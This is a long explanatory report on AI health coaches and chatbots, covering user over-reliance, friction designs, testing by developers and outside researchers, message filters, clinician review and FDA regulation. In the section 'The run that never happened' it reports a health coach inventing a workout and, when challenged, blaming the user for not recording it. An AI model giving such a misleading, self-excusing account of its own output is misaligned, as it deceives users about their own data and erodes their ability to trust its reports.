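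People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while explaining how language models produce errors had no clear additional effect. The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Readers became somewhat less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for company when lonely.

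Lower trust is useful only if people reject more bad advice than good. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured attitudes and didn't ask participants to accept or reject answers. The cards do seem to have had more effect on the people who most needed them, because those who knew least about AI started with more trust and lost more of it. This finding is tentative because the knowledge test had only two questions.

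Teaching people how to check an answer is harder than telling them to be careful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave participants AI-written guidelines for researching whether a language model's answers to difficult questions were right. The guidelines did not improve results overall, and participants who had them did worse in the first round. The guidelines may have distracted people from their own line of thought, or they may have been poor. Experience with chatbots may not be enough either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of general web search, people more familiar with chatbots were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

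### Adjusting to the user's trust

Measures that apply to every suggestion take time even when a user is already careful. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested help that depended on how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. They then saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

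Trust in the AI strongly affected the doctors' decisions. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. These figures count only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, so they aren't comparable with those from the meal experiment.

The software added reasons why the AI's answer might be right when trust fell below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. An automated health coach that did this might tell a trusting user that knee pain is probably from overuse, but that swelling and a fever would suggest an infection.

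Both kinds of explanation helped. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now dated language model, over-reliance at moments of high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at moments of low trust fell from 65% to 44%. The share of correct final answers at those moments rose from 58% to 68%. The test had only 30 people in each group, but earlier tests with a simulated AI gave similar results for doctors and the public.

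Showing the same explanations every time worked less well, and sometimes worse than showing none. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help users with low trust.

This is the most promising result for reducing both kinds of mistake, but it would be hard to reproduce in a health app. Participants learned the correct answer after every round, but app users with a headache don't. Participants also reported their trust 30 times. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's answers and the AI's record instead, but their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only 0.51, and none of their methods reliably detected when trust was very high or low.

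Watching how people use a chatbot might work better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people in which those who relied too much on a language model often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task carefully. A health app can't detect whether someone thinks before following a bedtime suggestion, but it could record that they accept every suggestion within two seconds.

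The method could also be misused. An app that detects falling trust and responds with better arguments is adapting its persuasion after each refusal, which Yeung warned about. If the app is suggesting a supplement that its company sells, the user would be better off staying suspicious. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the software is tracking their trust, which seems like the minimum a company should do.

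### Testing a suggestion with a coin

Users can judge some suggestions better by running an experiment on themselves. Suppose a user wants to know whether skipping coffee after lunch improves their sleep. Each morning they toss a coin to decide whether to skip the afternoon coffee or drink it as usual. The next morning, before looking at the app, they rate their sleep from 0 to 100. After a few weeks they compare their average ratings for days with and without afternoon coffee.

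Tossing a coin to decide when to use a remedy matters because people tend to try one after a bad night, when the next night is likely to be better anyway (regression to the mean). Random choice spreads bad nights, stressful weeks and colds evenly across both conditions, apart from chance differences. This applies the logic of a micro-randomised trial to one person. An app could toss the coin and keep the record for the user.

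The number of nights needed depends on how much sleep varies and how large an effect the user wants to detect:

nights in each condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the suggestion does nothing. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means it would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier sleep example, the results are:

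| Effect on the rating | Nights in each condition | Whole experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 112 | More than seven months |
| 10 points | 11 | About three weeks |

A user can find out in three weeks whether coffee badly disrupts their sleep, but would need most of a year to detect a small benefit from an earlier bedtime. A short experiment that finds no effect doesn't show that a suggestion is useless, because with 11 nights in each condition, the user would detect a real 3-point effect only about one time in seven.

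The calculation assumes that the nights are independent, which they usually aren't. In the earlier example, one night's score had a correlation of 0.4 with the next. Tossing a coin every day limits the problem, because good and bad spells then include days of both kinds. If the user instead gave up afternoon coffee for one long stretch and then drank it for another, they would need about 260 nights of each to detect a 3-point effect. The coin doesn't help if the suggestion has effects that last several days, such as catching up on lost sleep, and the user would then have to leave gaps between conditions.

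Tossing a coin also doesn't remove the user's expectations, since they know whether they had coffee. Someone who tests 20 useless tips this way can expect one to look effective by chance. The method suits only habits that are safe to start and stop, not decisions such as whether to take a prescribed medicine or see a doctor about chest pain.

### Talking through one's own data

Some designers want to help users think about their data without a formal experiment. Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a prototype companion for step and sleep data, described in *Designing KRIYA*. In the morning, users choose a realistic range for the day instead of a single target. In the evening, the software shows how far the result differed from expectations and offers possible reasons. Users can also ask how a small change, such as a short walk after class, would affect their chances of staying within the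 range.

Eighteen students tried KRIYA with invented data in one-hour interviews. They found it usable and described looking at the data as interpretation rather than a test of their performance. This could relieve some of the pressure that streaks and red scores create. But there was no comparison group and nobody used their own data, so the study can't show whether KRIYA improves people's judgement. A list of plausible reasons for a bad night could strengthen a false belief, because the user has no way to tell which reason is right. KRIYA's "what-if" questions would be more useful if they led users to test a possible reason, using a coin toss to decide which nights to try a change.

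Tools could also help users reflect on how they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people were often surprised to learn how they used language models for personal questions, and it suggests tools that show them these patterns. For instance, a health chatbot could tell a user that they had asked about headaches 14 times this month and never mentioned seeing a doctor. Whether this would change what the user does is still unknown.

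### Dislike, unequal benefits and lost advice

Developers, especially those who depend on subscriptions, have a reason to avoid measures that make people think. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher named Riva, who expects people to abandon consumer apps that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their decisions.

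The measured dislike was small, however. When people rated how much they would like to use the designs often, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 out of 5 and the simpler ones 3.78, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the whole study took about 15 minutes, and a 30-second wait that is tolerable for a dozen questions could become infuriating in an app that someone opens every morning. Letting users set the delay themselves, as they would an evening alarm, might help because they would know why it was there.

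These measures may mostly help people who already enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people high in need for cognition also learned more from explanations alone (0.39, against 0.26).

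The gap in how much forcing helps people who enjoy hard thinking (those high in "need for cognition") and people who don't depends on the task. Forcing helped both groups almost equally with the simpler part of the meal question, spotting the ingredient to remove. The share of right answers rose from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The people high in need for cognition disliked forcing, while the others liked it about as much as the simpler designs. So a developer shouldn't assume that people who dislike hard thinking will reject a short pause or a simple question. They may need an easier task, such as checking one fact instead of judging the whole suggestion.

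The most serious objection is that friction can stop people from following good advice. There are hints of this in the meal results, and in health it could be dangerous. A chatbot that correctly tells someone to call an ambulance shouldn't first ask them to diagnose themselves or make them wait to reflect.

### More friction for riskier advice

A sensible compromise is to add friction only where a mistake would be serious. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the symptom. Neither study tested such a system.

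For a health coach, the amount of friction could depend on both the stakes and the direction of the advice:

| Suggestion | Friction |
|---|---|
| Go to bed 40 minutes earlier | None, with an easy way to refuse |
| Train hard after a week of poor sleep | One question first, such as whether anything hurts |
| Stay at home with chest pain | Warning signs to check and a prompt to call a nurse or doctor before relying on the advice |
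| Call an ambulance | None |

This would save users' patience for important decisions. A warning that appears twice a year is also harder to ignore than one under every answer.

The software has to recognise a risky case, though, and the same error that produces bad advice could also keep the safeguard from triggering. A chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for a strained muscle may classify the conversation as low risk and show no warning. Developers can reduce this danger by basing the friction on what the user reports instead of on the model's conclusion. Any mention of chest pain would then trigger the extra questions, even if the model had attributed the pain to a strain. Many people with harmless chest pain would have to answer them too, and users who didn't mention their chest pain would still get no warning.

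## What developers, clinicians and outside testers check

A user who gets a bad suggestion without a warning depends on other people's checks. These can cover the suggestion itself, the general quality of the system that produced it, or the system's effect on users over months. One kind of check can't replace another, because an automated coach that gives good answers on average can still give one person dangerous advice, and even if all its messages are sound, it may not make anyone healthier.

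The checks also differ in timing, in how much they cover and in their power to stop a suggestion:

| Check | What it examines | When | How much it covers | Power over a bad suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | General quality | Before release and after changes | Hundreds or thousands of sample questions | Can delay or change the product |
| Automated filter | Each suggestion | Just before delivery | Every message | Can block it |
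| Clinician | A suggestion the user brings | After delivery | Very few messages | Can tell the user to ignore it |
| Outside test | General quality | After release | Dozens or hundreds of cases | None, except through publicity |
| Long trial | Effect on users | Over months | Up to thousands of people | None directly |

### How Google tested its coach

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tested an experimental chatbot, the forerunner of its Health Coach, that answered Fitbit users' questions about their own data. The tests covered safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation (SHARP).

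Google put together 385 realistic questions, and later a set of 415 for an expanded version. One was "Should I start going to bed earlier?" Fifteen physicians and scientists, some of them Google employees, judged the answers' safety and medical accuracy. They assumed the user would believe the answer and act on it, then rated how serious and how likely the harm would be. Eighteen raters without clinical expertise judged qualities such as helpfulness and tone. Another 19,490 questions were meant to provoke dangerous, hateful or sexual replies.

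The raters needed detailed instructions to rate consistently. Agreement among the non-clinical raters, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.05 without written guidelines and 0.75 with them. Much fitness and wellness advice has no medical guideline to compare it with, so the clinical raters looked mainly for statements that contradicted medical consensus. Advice with no good evidence for or against it could therefore pass.

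Google then released the chatbot to volunteers, and 13,300 people used it over five months. They complained that it couldn't answer questions about some of their data, told them obvious things and forgot earlier conversations. Google added more data types and a memory. This kind of release is good at finding faults that annoy people, but it can miss plausible wrong answers because users who believe them have no reason to complain.

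The paper describes how Google tested the chatbot but reports no rates of error or harm. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) reports that later work on the coach itself included more than a million human ratings and over 100,000 hours of human evaluation, but it doesn't give error rates either.

Google's *Consumer Health Advisory Panel* lists 12 members with backgrounds that include medicine, fitness and artificial intelligence, among them Susannah Fox, a former chief technology officer of the US health department. The panel gives feedback and guidance during development, which can improve the coach's general approach, but its members won't see the individual messages that users receive.

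### What a test of single answers leaves out

OpenAI's main public test is HealthBench, a *benchmark*, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create its 5,000 realistic conversations. Doctors also wrote a checklist for each conversation. TechRound reports a total of 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. A language model, GPT-4.1, uses the checklist to score each reply between 0 and 1.

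A checklist for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 5 for plain language. A clear reply that asks how long the pain has lasted but never mentions an ambulance would score 10 out of 20, or 0.5, which looks mediocre even though the reply could be fatal. Averaging scores across questions makes such failures even harder to see. A model that scores 0.9 on each of 99 everyday questions and 0 on one emergency averages 0.89.

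*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Newer models score higher on average, but that doesn't show that their worst answers have improved.

The choice of test also matters, because success at clinicians' tasks is weak evidence of how well a model handles conversations with worried patients. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users got in May 2026, did about as well on a combination of health tests as the company's most advanced models at the time. One of those tests was HealthBench Professional, which covers clinical tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* explains.

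Each HealthBench conversation ends with a question from the user, and the benchmark scores only the next reply. In real use, that reply affects what the user says next. If the model doesn't ask about a fever, the user may never mention it. Bean and colleagues' trial showed how much this can matter, since models that did very well when given a full written case were far less useful to people who had to describe the problem themselves. A benchmark of single answers also can't detect harm from a series of replies, such as thirty bedtime reminders that might each earn full marks but together drive someone to worry about sleep.

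Doctors have rated too few of the model's answers to fill these gaps through volume alone. HTN reports that physicians had given OpenAI feedback on more than 600,000 occasions by the launch of ChatGPT Health, when 230 million people a week were asking health questions. At one question per person per week, users would ask 600,000 questions in about 26 minutes.

### Filters that screen every message

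Only software is fast enough to check every suggestion before it reaches the user. In a typical design, the coach drafts a message and a second model estimates how likely the draft is to cause harm. If the estimate is above a set limit, the system blocks the draft, replaces it or asks for a new one. The UK AI Security Institute used such a filter in its advice trial.

Even a good filter makes many mistakes when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a coach drafts a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of harmful drafts but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones:

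- It blocks 900 harmful messages and lets 100 through.
- It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages.

Only about 8% of the blocked messages were harmful. A developer can lower the limit to catch some of the remaining 100 harmful messages, but the filter will then block more good advice. The filter also has no information about the user that the coach lacks. If a user hasn't mentioned taking blood thinners, the second model has no more basis than the first for flagging a painkiller that is dangerous with them.

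Developers filter suggestions for harm because they can define it fairly well in advance. They can list warning signs, such as advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and ask clinicians to mark examples. Usefulness depends on the user's goals, what they already know and what happens after they follow the advice. Little of this is in the text, so a filter can pass a suggestion that is safe but useless. Winslow and colleagues conclude that automated judges suit well-defined criteria but don't match human ratings well on helpfulness.

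Checking a message after users receive it protects them less than checking it beforehand. Engadget's *Fitbit Air review* describes a workout summary in Google's app headlined "You clearly didn't get the memo about taking it easy today." A neutral headline replaced it minutes later, for whatever reason, but the reviewer had already read the first one.

### Clinicians on request

Some companies offer access to a human. Android Authority's *WHOOP’s answer to the Fitbit Air is doctor access in its app* (2026) reports that in May 2026, WHOOP announced plans to launch video consultations with clinicians inside its app in the United States that summer. The clinician would see data from the member's band and any blood tests and medical history on file. Quartz (2026) reports that members would pay a separate fee. WHOOP says the service doesn't replace a regular doctor or emergency care.

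The consultation is a limited check on the coach because the member has to start it. Members are most likely to pay for a call when they are worried, but the most dangerous suggestions may be those that reassure them. For example, a member whose coach has just explained away their chest pain has little reason to book a call.

Most users of wearables don't take their questions to a clinician. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, cites a British poll of 2,000 adults in which more than 60% searched online for help understanding their data and 28% consulted a medical professional. Google tells users of its coach to consult a healthcare provider before making any changes to their health plan, but few people could do that with a product that sends new suggestions every day.

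Could clinicians read the messages before users do? The Indian Express' *Whoop launches on-demand clinician access, new health AI features amid rising competition* puts WHOOP's users at over 2.5 million. Suppose each gets three messages a day and a clinician takes 30 seconds to read one:

2,500,000 × 3 × 30 seconds = 225 million seconds = 62,500 hours a day

That would take more than 7,800 clinicians working eight hours a day, every day of the year. At $100 an hour, their time would cost about $910 per user per year, while a WHOOP membership costs between $199 and $359. Thirty seconds is also barely enough to read a message, let alone compare it with the user's records.

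Reading one message in 1,000 would take only eight clinicians. But if one message in 10,000 were dangerous, users would get 750 dangerous messages a day, and the clinicians would come across one every day or two. Sampling can therefore measure the system's general quality, but it protects almost nobody from a particular bad suggestion. A filter could instead pass the riskiest 1% of messages to clinicians, which would take about 78 of them. They would catch more dangerous messages, but they would never see those the filter wrongly judged safe. Advice to call an ambulance also couldn't wait for approval.

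Reviewers may come to defer too. If 999 messages in 1,000 are fine, a clinician who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time and may never hear about the exceptions. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly, even though they had made their own diagnosis first. A reviewer who starts from a finished message has no earlier judgment of their own to compare it with, and might defer more. A company could test for this by adding messages it knows are bad to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

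Clinicians can also trust the data too little. Boxall showed wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month of appointments, and all of them dismissed it as unreliable. This is one person's experience, and it concerned sensor readings, not suggestions. But a clinician who ignores the data can't tell whether the coach drew the right conclusion from it.

### Independent tests in 2026

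Outside testers have no product to sell and can publish results that a developer might keep to itself. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran the test in which ChatGPT Health underrated more than half of emergencies, and published the results on February 23. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the product, which OpenAI had launched in January.

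To test ChatGPT Health, clinicians wrote 60 patient scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Researchers varied each scenario in 16 ways, which produced 960 replies, and compared the replies with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. It did well on the cases in between.

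The scale explains the direction of these errors, since nobody can rate an emergency too high or a trivial complaint too low, but not why there were so many. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled with less obvious ones such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. The 960 replies come from only 60 scenarios, so a few hard cases could have changed the percentages a lot. The results also describe the product as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI has since changed both the models and the product.

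A test of skin cancer apps gave even more varied results. Researchers led by Northwestern University gave ten apps two clinical photographs of a skin lesion from each of 193 patients. Biopsies had shown that 110 lesions were benign and 83 were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas. The researchers wanted an app to flag at least 90% of the dangerous lesions (its *sensitivity*) and clear at least 80% of the benign ones (its *specificity*).

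HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) reports that no app met the targets for both sensitivity and specificity. Two met the sensitivity target and one met the specificity target. Sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%. Either number alone would be misleading, because an app can catch every cancer by flagging every photograph. Two apps caught all 20 melanomas, but their specificity was about 14%, so they wrongly flagged roughly six in seven lesions that should have been cleared. Another app missed all 20.

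Results at home could be worse, because trained staff took the photographs, as International Business Times Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* notes. The study also included too few patients with darker skin. But doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough for a biopsy, so the apps might do better at recognising ordinary moles as harmless.

The researchers didn't name the apps, so anyone with the app that missed every melanoma can't learn from the study that they should delete it. Products also come and go faster than researchers can test them. Six of the 16 apps that originally qualified had disappeared by April 2026.

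### Whether users end up better off

An accuracy test can't show how people will use an app or what would have happened without it. A Dutch trial looked at both among nearly 20,000 people in one health insurance plan, some of whom got free access to an AI skin app. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that after a year, people with the app were no more likely than the control group to have a skin cancer diagnosis, but they had made more healthcare visits for benign lesions.

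The app may have been poor, but according to The Hospitalist, the researchers suspect that people in the control group were unusually motivated to see a doctor about suspicious growths. If so, many of them would have found their cancers without an app. Even a very accurate app adds little for people who already get suspicious spots examined. It might do more for people who wouldn't otherwise see a doctor, and the trial doesn't rule that out.

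Whoever pays for a product has a reason to ask for this kind of evidence. WHOOP has been expanding from athletic recovery into chronic illness, and Health Data Management's *WHOOP says its most engaged members are 65 or older* (2026) reports that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, wants to see what changes for patients, which high engagement wouldn't show. An insurer can stop paying for a coach that has no effect, though it can't stop a bad suggestion from reaching a user.

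### The run that never happened

In May 2026, shortly before Google's health coach left its preview, the reviewer Will Sattelberg tested it with a new Fitbit band. The coach correctly mentioned his previous night's sleep and a recent workout, but it also mentioned a five-mile run he had never taken. When he objected, the coach admitted inventing the run but suggested that he might have failed to record it, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would*. Sattelberg's later review, 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker*, gives the distance as six miles and adds that the coach had built its daily advice to him around the run.

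A harm filter would probably have passed the message, because taking an easy day after a long run isn't dangerous. A clinician who saw only the text would have approved it for the same reason.

Google's tests before release could have caught this kind of mistake. One sample question was when the user last ran more than a mile, and raters had to judge whether each answer used personal data correctly. But a small test can easily miss a rare error. If the coach invented a workout in one message out of 1,000, a test with 415 questions would have a 34% chance of finding at least one case. At that rate, if 500,000 users each got one message a day, it would happen 500 times daily.

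The best check here would have been a simple comparison of each message with the user's log before sending it. Software can pick out every workout the message mentions and look for a matching entry. If there is none, and the user hasn't mentioned the workout in conversation, the message shouldn't go out. This takes no medical knowledge and could cover every message.

Sattelberg caught the error because he could remember, without relying on the watch, that he hadn't run five miles the day before. He also needed to see the reason for the coach's advice. If the message had been only "Take it easy today", the invented run would have shaped his training without his knowing. A user who often forgets to record workouts, or who is asked about a short walk three weeks ago, might well believe the coach's excuse.

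Smaller mistakes were harder to notice. Sattelberg reports that the coach called his heart rate during squats "steady" when it had varied, and praised him for a longer workout streak than he had earned. He found these mistakes by reading the coach's replies carefully, which he thought users shouldn't have to do for $10 a month.

Users may have no way to notice a wrong calorie count. TechRadar's *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’* reports that Fitbit users have found inaccuracies in Google Health's food tracking. Someone with a packaged meal can compare the app's figure with the label. But suppose the app records a restaurant curry as 500 calories when it contains 900. Remembering the meal doesn't tell the user how many calories it had, so the coach's suggestion that there is room for dessert looks well founded.

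The database comparison that would have exposed the invented run doesn't catch this error, because the coach's message matches the log and the log is wrong. A dietitian who reviewed the log would be working from the same wrong figures. Finding the error requires measuring the food independently. The person eating the curry can't do that, but a developer or an outside tester could, for example by sending sample meals to a laboratory and comparing the results with the app's figures.

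## What regulators and courts check

In the United States, a company may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling an automated health coach, but only if the law counts the coach as a medical device. That depends on its *intended use*, the purpose for which the company offers it. The legal definition covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. A pulse sensor sold to hikers and an identical one sold for monitoring heart disease can therefore fall under different rules. To determine intended use, FDA considers a product's functions and screens as well as its advertising, so careful wording alone doesn't settle the question.

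In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some software that advises health professionals. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision support in January 2026.

### The wellness category

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) defines a *general wellness product* as one that is low risk and that the company intends only for general wellness, such as better sleep, fitness or weight management. The company can mention a chronic disease if it says only that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and if experts generally accept the link. A sleep app can claim that good sleep habits may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

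FDA doesn't intend to check whether products in this category follow the rules for medical devices, which include registering the product, controlling its quality and reporting injuries. FDA also points out that belonging to the category doesn't mean a product works, and the agency's list of acceptable wellness claims includes improving the flow of qi.

A product fails the low-risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could be dangerous without specific controls, such as a laser. FDA's examples of risky products include tanning lamps, implants and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity. Advice can also cause physical injury. In Said's example, a watch prompts a tired runner to train hard, and she strains a muscle. FDA mentions inaccuracy as a risk of exercise tracking but still treats a tracker that makes no disease claims as low risk.

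The 2026 revision mainly concerns wearables. In mid-2025, FDA insisted that any product estimating blood pressure was a medical device. The law firm Covington describes the new guidance as a departure from that position, because a wristband can now show blood pressure as a wellness measure if the company has validated the readings, which it can do itself. At an industry town hall, FDA said it has no specific requirements for how companies validate a reading, and it encourages but doesn't require them to publish the results.

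### What a wellness app can say about a worrying reading

A wellness product can tell users that seeing a health professional may be helpful, on four conditions:

- The message doesn't name a disease.
- It doesn't call the reading abnormal or diagnostic.
- It gives no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
- It isn't part of continuing alerts or monitoring meant to manage a disease.

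Covington asks how a product could flag a reading without implying that it is abnormal. At the town hall, FDA gave the example "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by advice to check with a doctor if this is unexpected. The software can send that message when the pulse passes 100 beats per minute, the usual threshold for an abnormally fast heartbeat. But it can't show that number, name the condition, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal. So a red warning could turn a wellness notification into a medical one, even if the wording stayed the same.

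These conditions stop wellness apps from making diagnoses, but also from giving users facts they could check. Someone who reads only that their pulse was "high" doesn't know what level is too high. FDA does allow comparisons with the user's own typical values, so an app could be more informative by saying that a resting pulse of 74 was well above the user's usual 62.

### Advice that a professional can review

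The exemption for decision support instead assumes that a trained person can catch the software's mistakes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists several conditions for the exemption, including that the software must support a health professional and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it to diagnose or treat a patient. FDA doubts that this kind of review is possible when a decision is urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

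Software that gives medical advice to patients can't use this exemption, even if it explains its advice well. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* says only that existing policies continue to apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Treating patients and doctors differently fits the evidence that laypeople are poor at spotting wrong medical answers. But Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors can defer too, so a doctor who is able to review a recommendation may not do so carefully.

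### Three suggestions under the rules

The rules sort the following suggestions very differently:

| Suggestion to a user | Purpose | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| "Sleep earlier" | Better sleep | Not a medical device |
| "Your glucose pattern suggests fewer evening carbohydrates" | Learning how food affects a healthy body | Can count as wellness |
| The same words | Managing diabetes | Medical device |
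| "Reduce your dose" | Changing a treatment | Medical device |

"Sleep earlier" is the easy case, because sleep management is on FDA's list of wellness purposes.

The glucose suggestion is harder to classify because a sensor that pierces the skin is a medical device even if its wearer is healthy. But the software that interprets the readings can be a separate product. FDA said at the town hall that software can count as a wellness product if it uses another device's glucose measurements to make recommendations for a wellness purpose. If the company offers the same software to people with diabetes for controlling their blood sugar, the software is guiding treatment.

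FDA excludes products from its wellness category if people use their output to make treatment decisions, such as medication dosing, so software that tells a user to reduce a dose doesn't qualify. The same recommendation might be exempt if it went to a doctor who could review the reasons and if the software met the remaining conditions.

Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, has a product close to the limit of what FDA treats as wellness. In 2024, it added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors. The feature analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it did not need to submit the feature to FDA before release. FDA's later answer about software that uses another device's readings supports that view, provided the recommendations stay within wellness. But a language model can write a new recommendation for every user.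 If someone mentions their insulin, the next reply could go beyond wellness without any change to the product's stated purpose.

The larger weakness of sorting products by intended use is how it handles general chatbots. A company that builds a dosing app has to deal with FDA, but a general chatbot may tell someone to reduce their dose during an ordinary conversation, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside FDA's oversight. The nonprofit Generation Patient wants more oversight of them, whether or not companies market them for health. That would match how people use them, since most health conversations among ChatGPT Health's first users took place outside its health area.

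### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI. FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

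The paper proposes judging risk along two axes. The first is how strongly the software directs the user or takes action. A score for the risk of future heart disease only informs the user, while a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department directs them. Software that acts under a professional's supervision and software that acts alone rank above both. The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, FDA says a system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

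A bedtime suggestion directs the user but can do little harm. "It's probably a strained muscle, so rest" may sound no more forceful, but it could be fatal if the user is having a heart attack. It is therefore better to sort suggestions by how strongly they direct the user and how much harm they could do than by the product's advertised purpose. The FDA recognises that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on, moving from general information about a medicine to an instruction to stop taking it. It is considering testing such software over realistic conversations, which would catch problems that tests of single replies miss.

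FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The Oxford trial supports this concern, since its participants chose among the models' suggested conditions only slightly better than chance.

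### Testing software like a trainee doctor

Because nobody can test every question that users might ask a chatbot, FDA suggests a *competency assessment*, modelled loosely on the way doctors qualify. The developer would first run benchmarks, like written exams, covering medical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes FDA's proposal to evaluate the product as users will receive it, not the underlying language model alone.

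Developers could confirm performance by running the software on past patients' questions, or by running it alongside real care without letting it affect anyone, but neither method shows how patients respond to its answers. Conversations with people playing patients could show whether the software asks about symptoms they haven't mentioned, and a prospective study could show what real users do next. FDA says such a study may not be necessary for every device. For software that advises people at home about symptoms, tests without users would miss the main problem in the Oxford trial, where the models did far better alone than people did with their help.

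After release, developers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That trade-off makes sense for software that keeps changing, especially if another company can update the language model inside it. FDA is also considering letting the model's developer describe the model to regulators in a confidential file.

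The trade would move some of the risk from developers to the first users, and it would work only if FDA acted on what monitoring found. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require new legislation.

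Most wellness coaches may see no change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions count as devices. Formal policy could take months or years. After a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

### "Talk to your doctor"

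The paper also covers advice that ends in a disclaimer. According to the summary on Mondaq, FDA is still considering whether "talk to your doctor" makes a suggestion to a patient any less directive. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, understood FDA to have already concluded that it doesn't, and agreed with that conclusion in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

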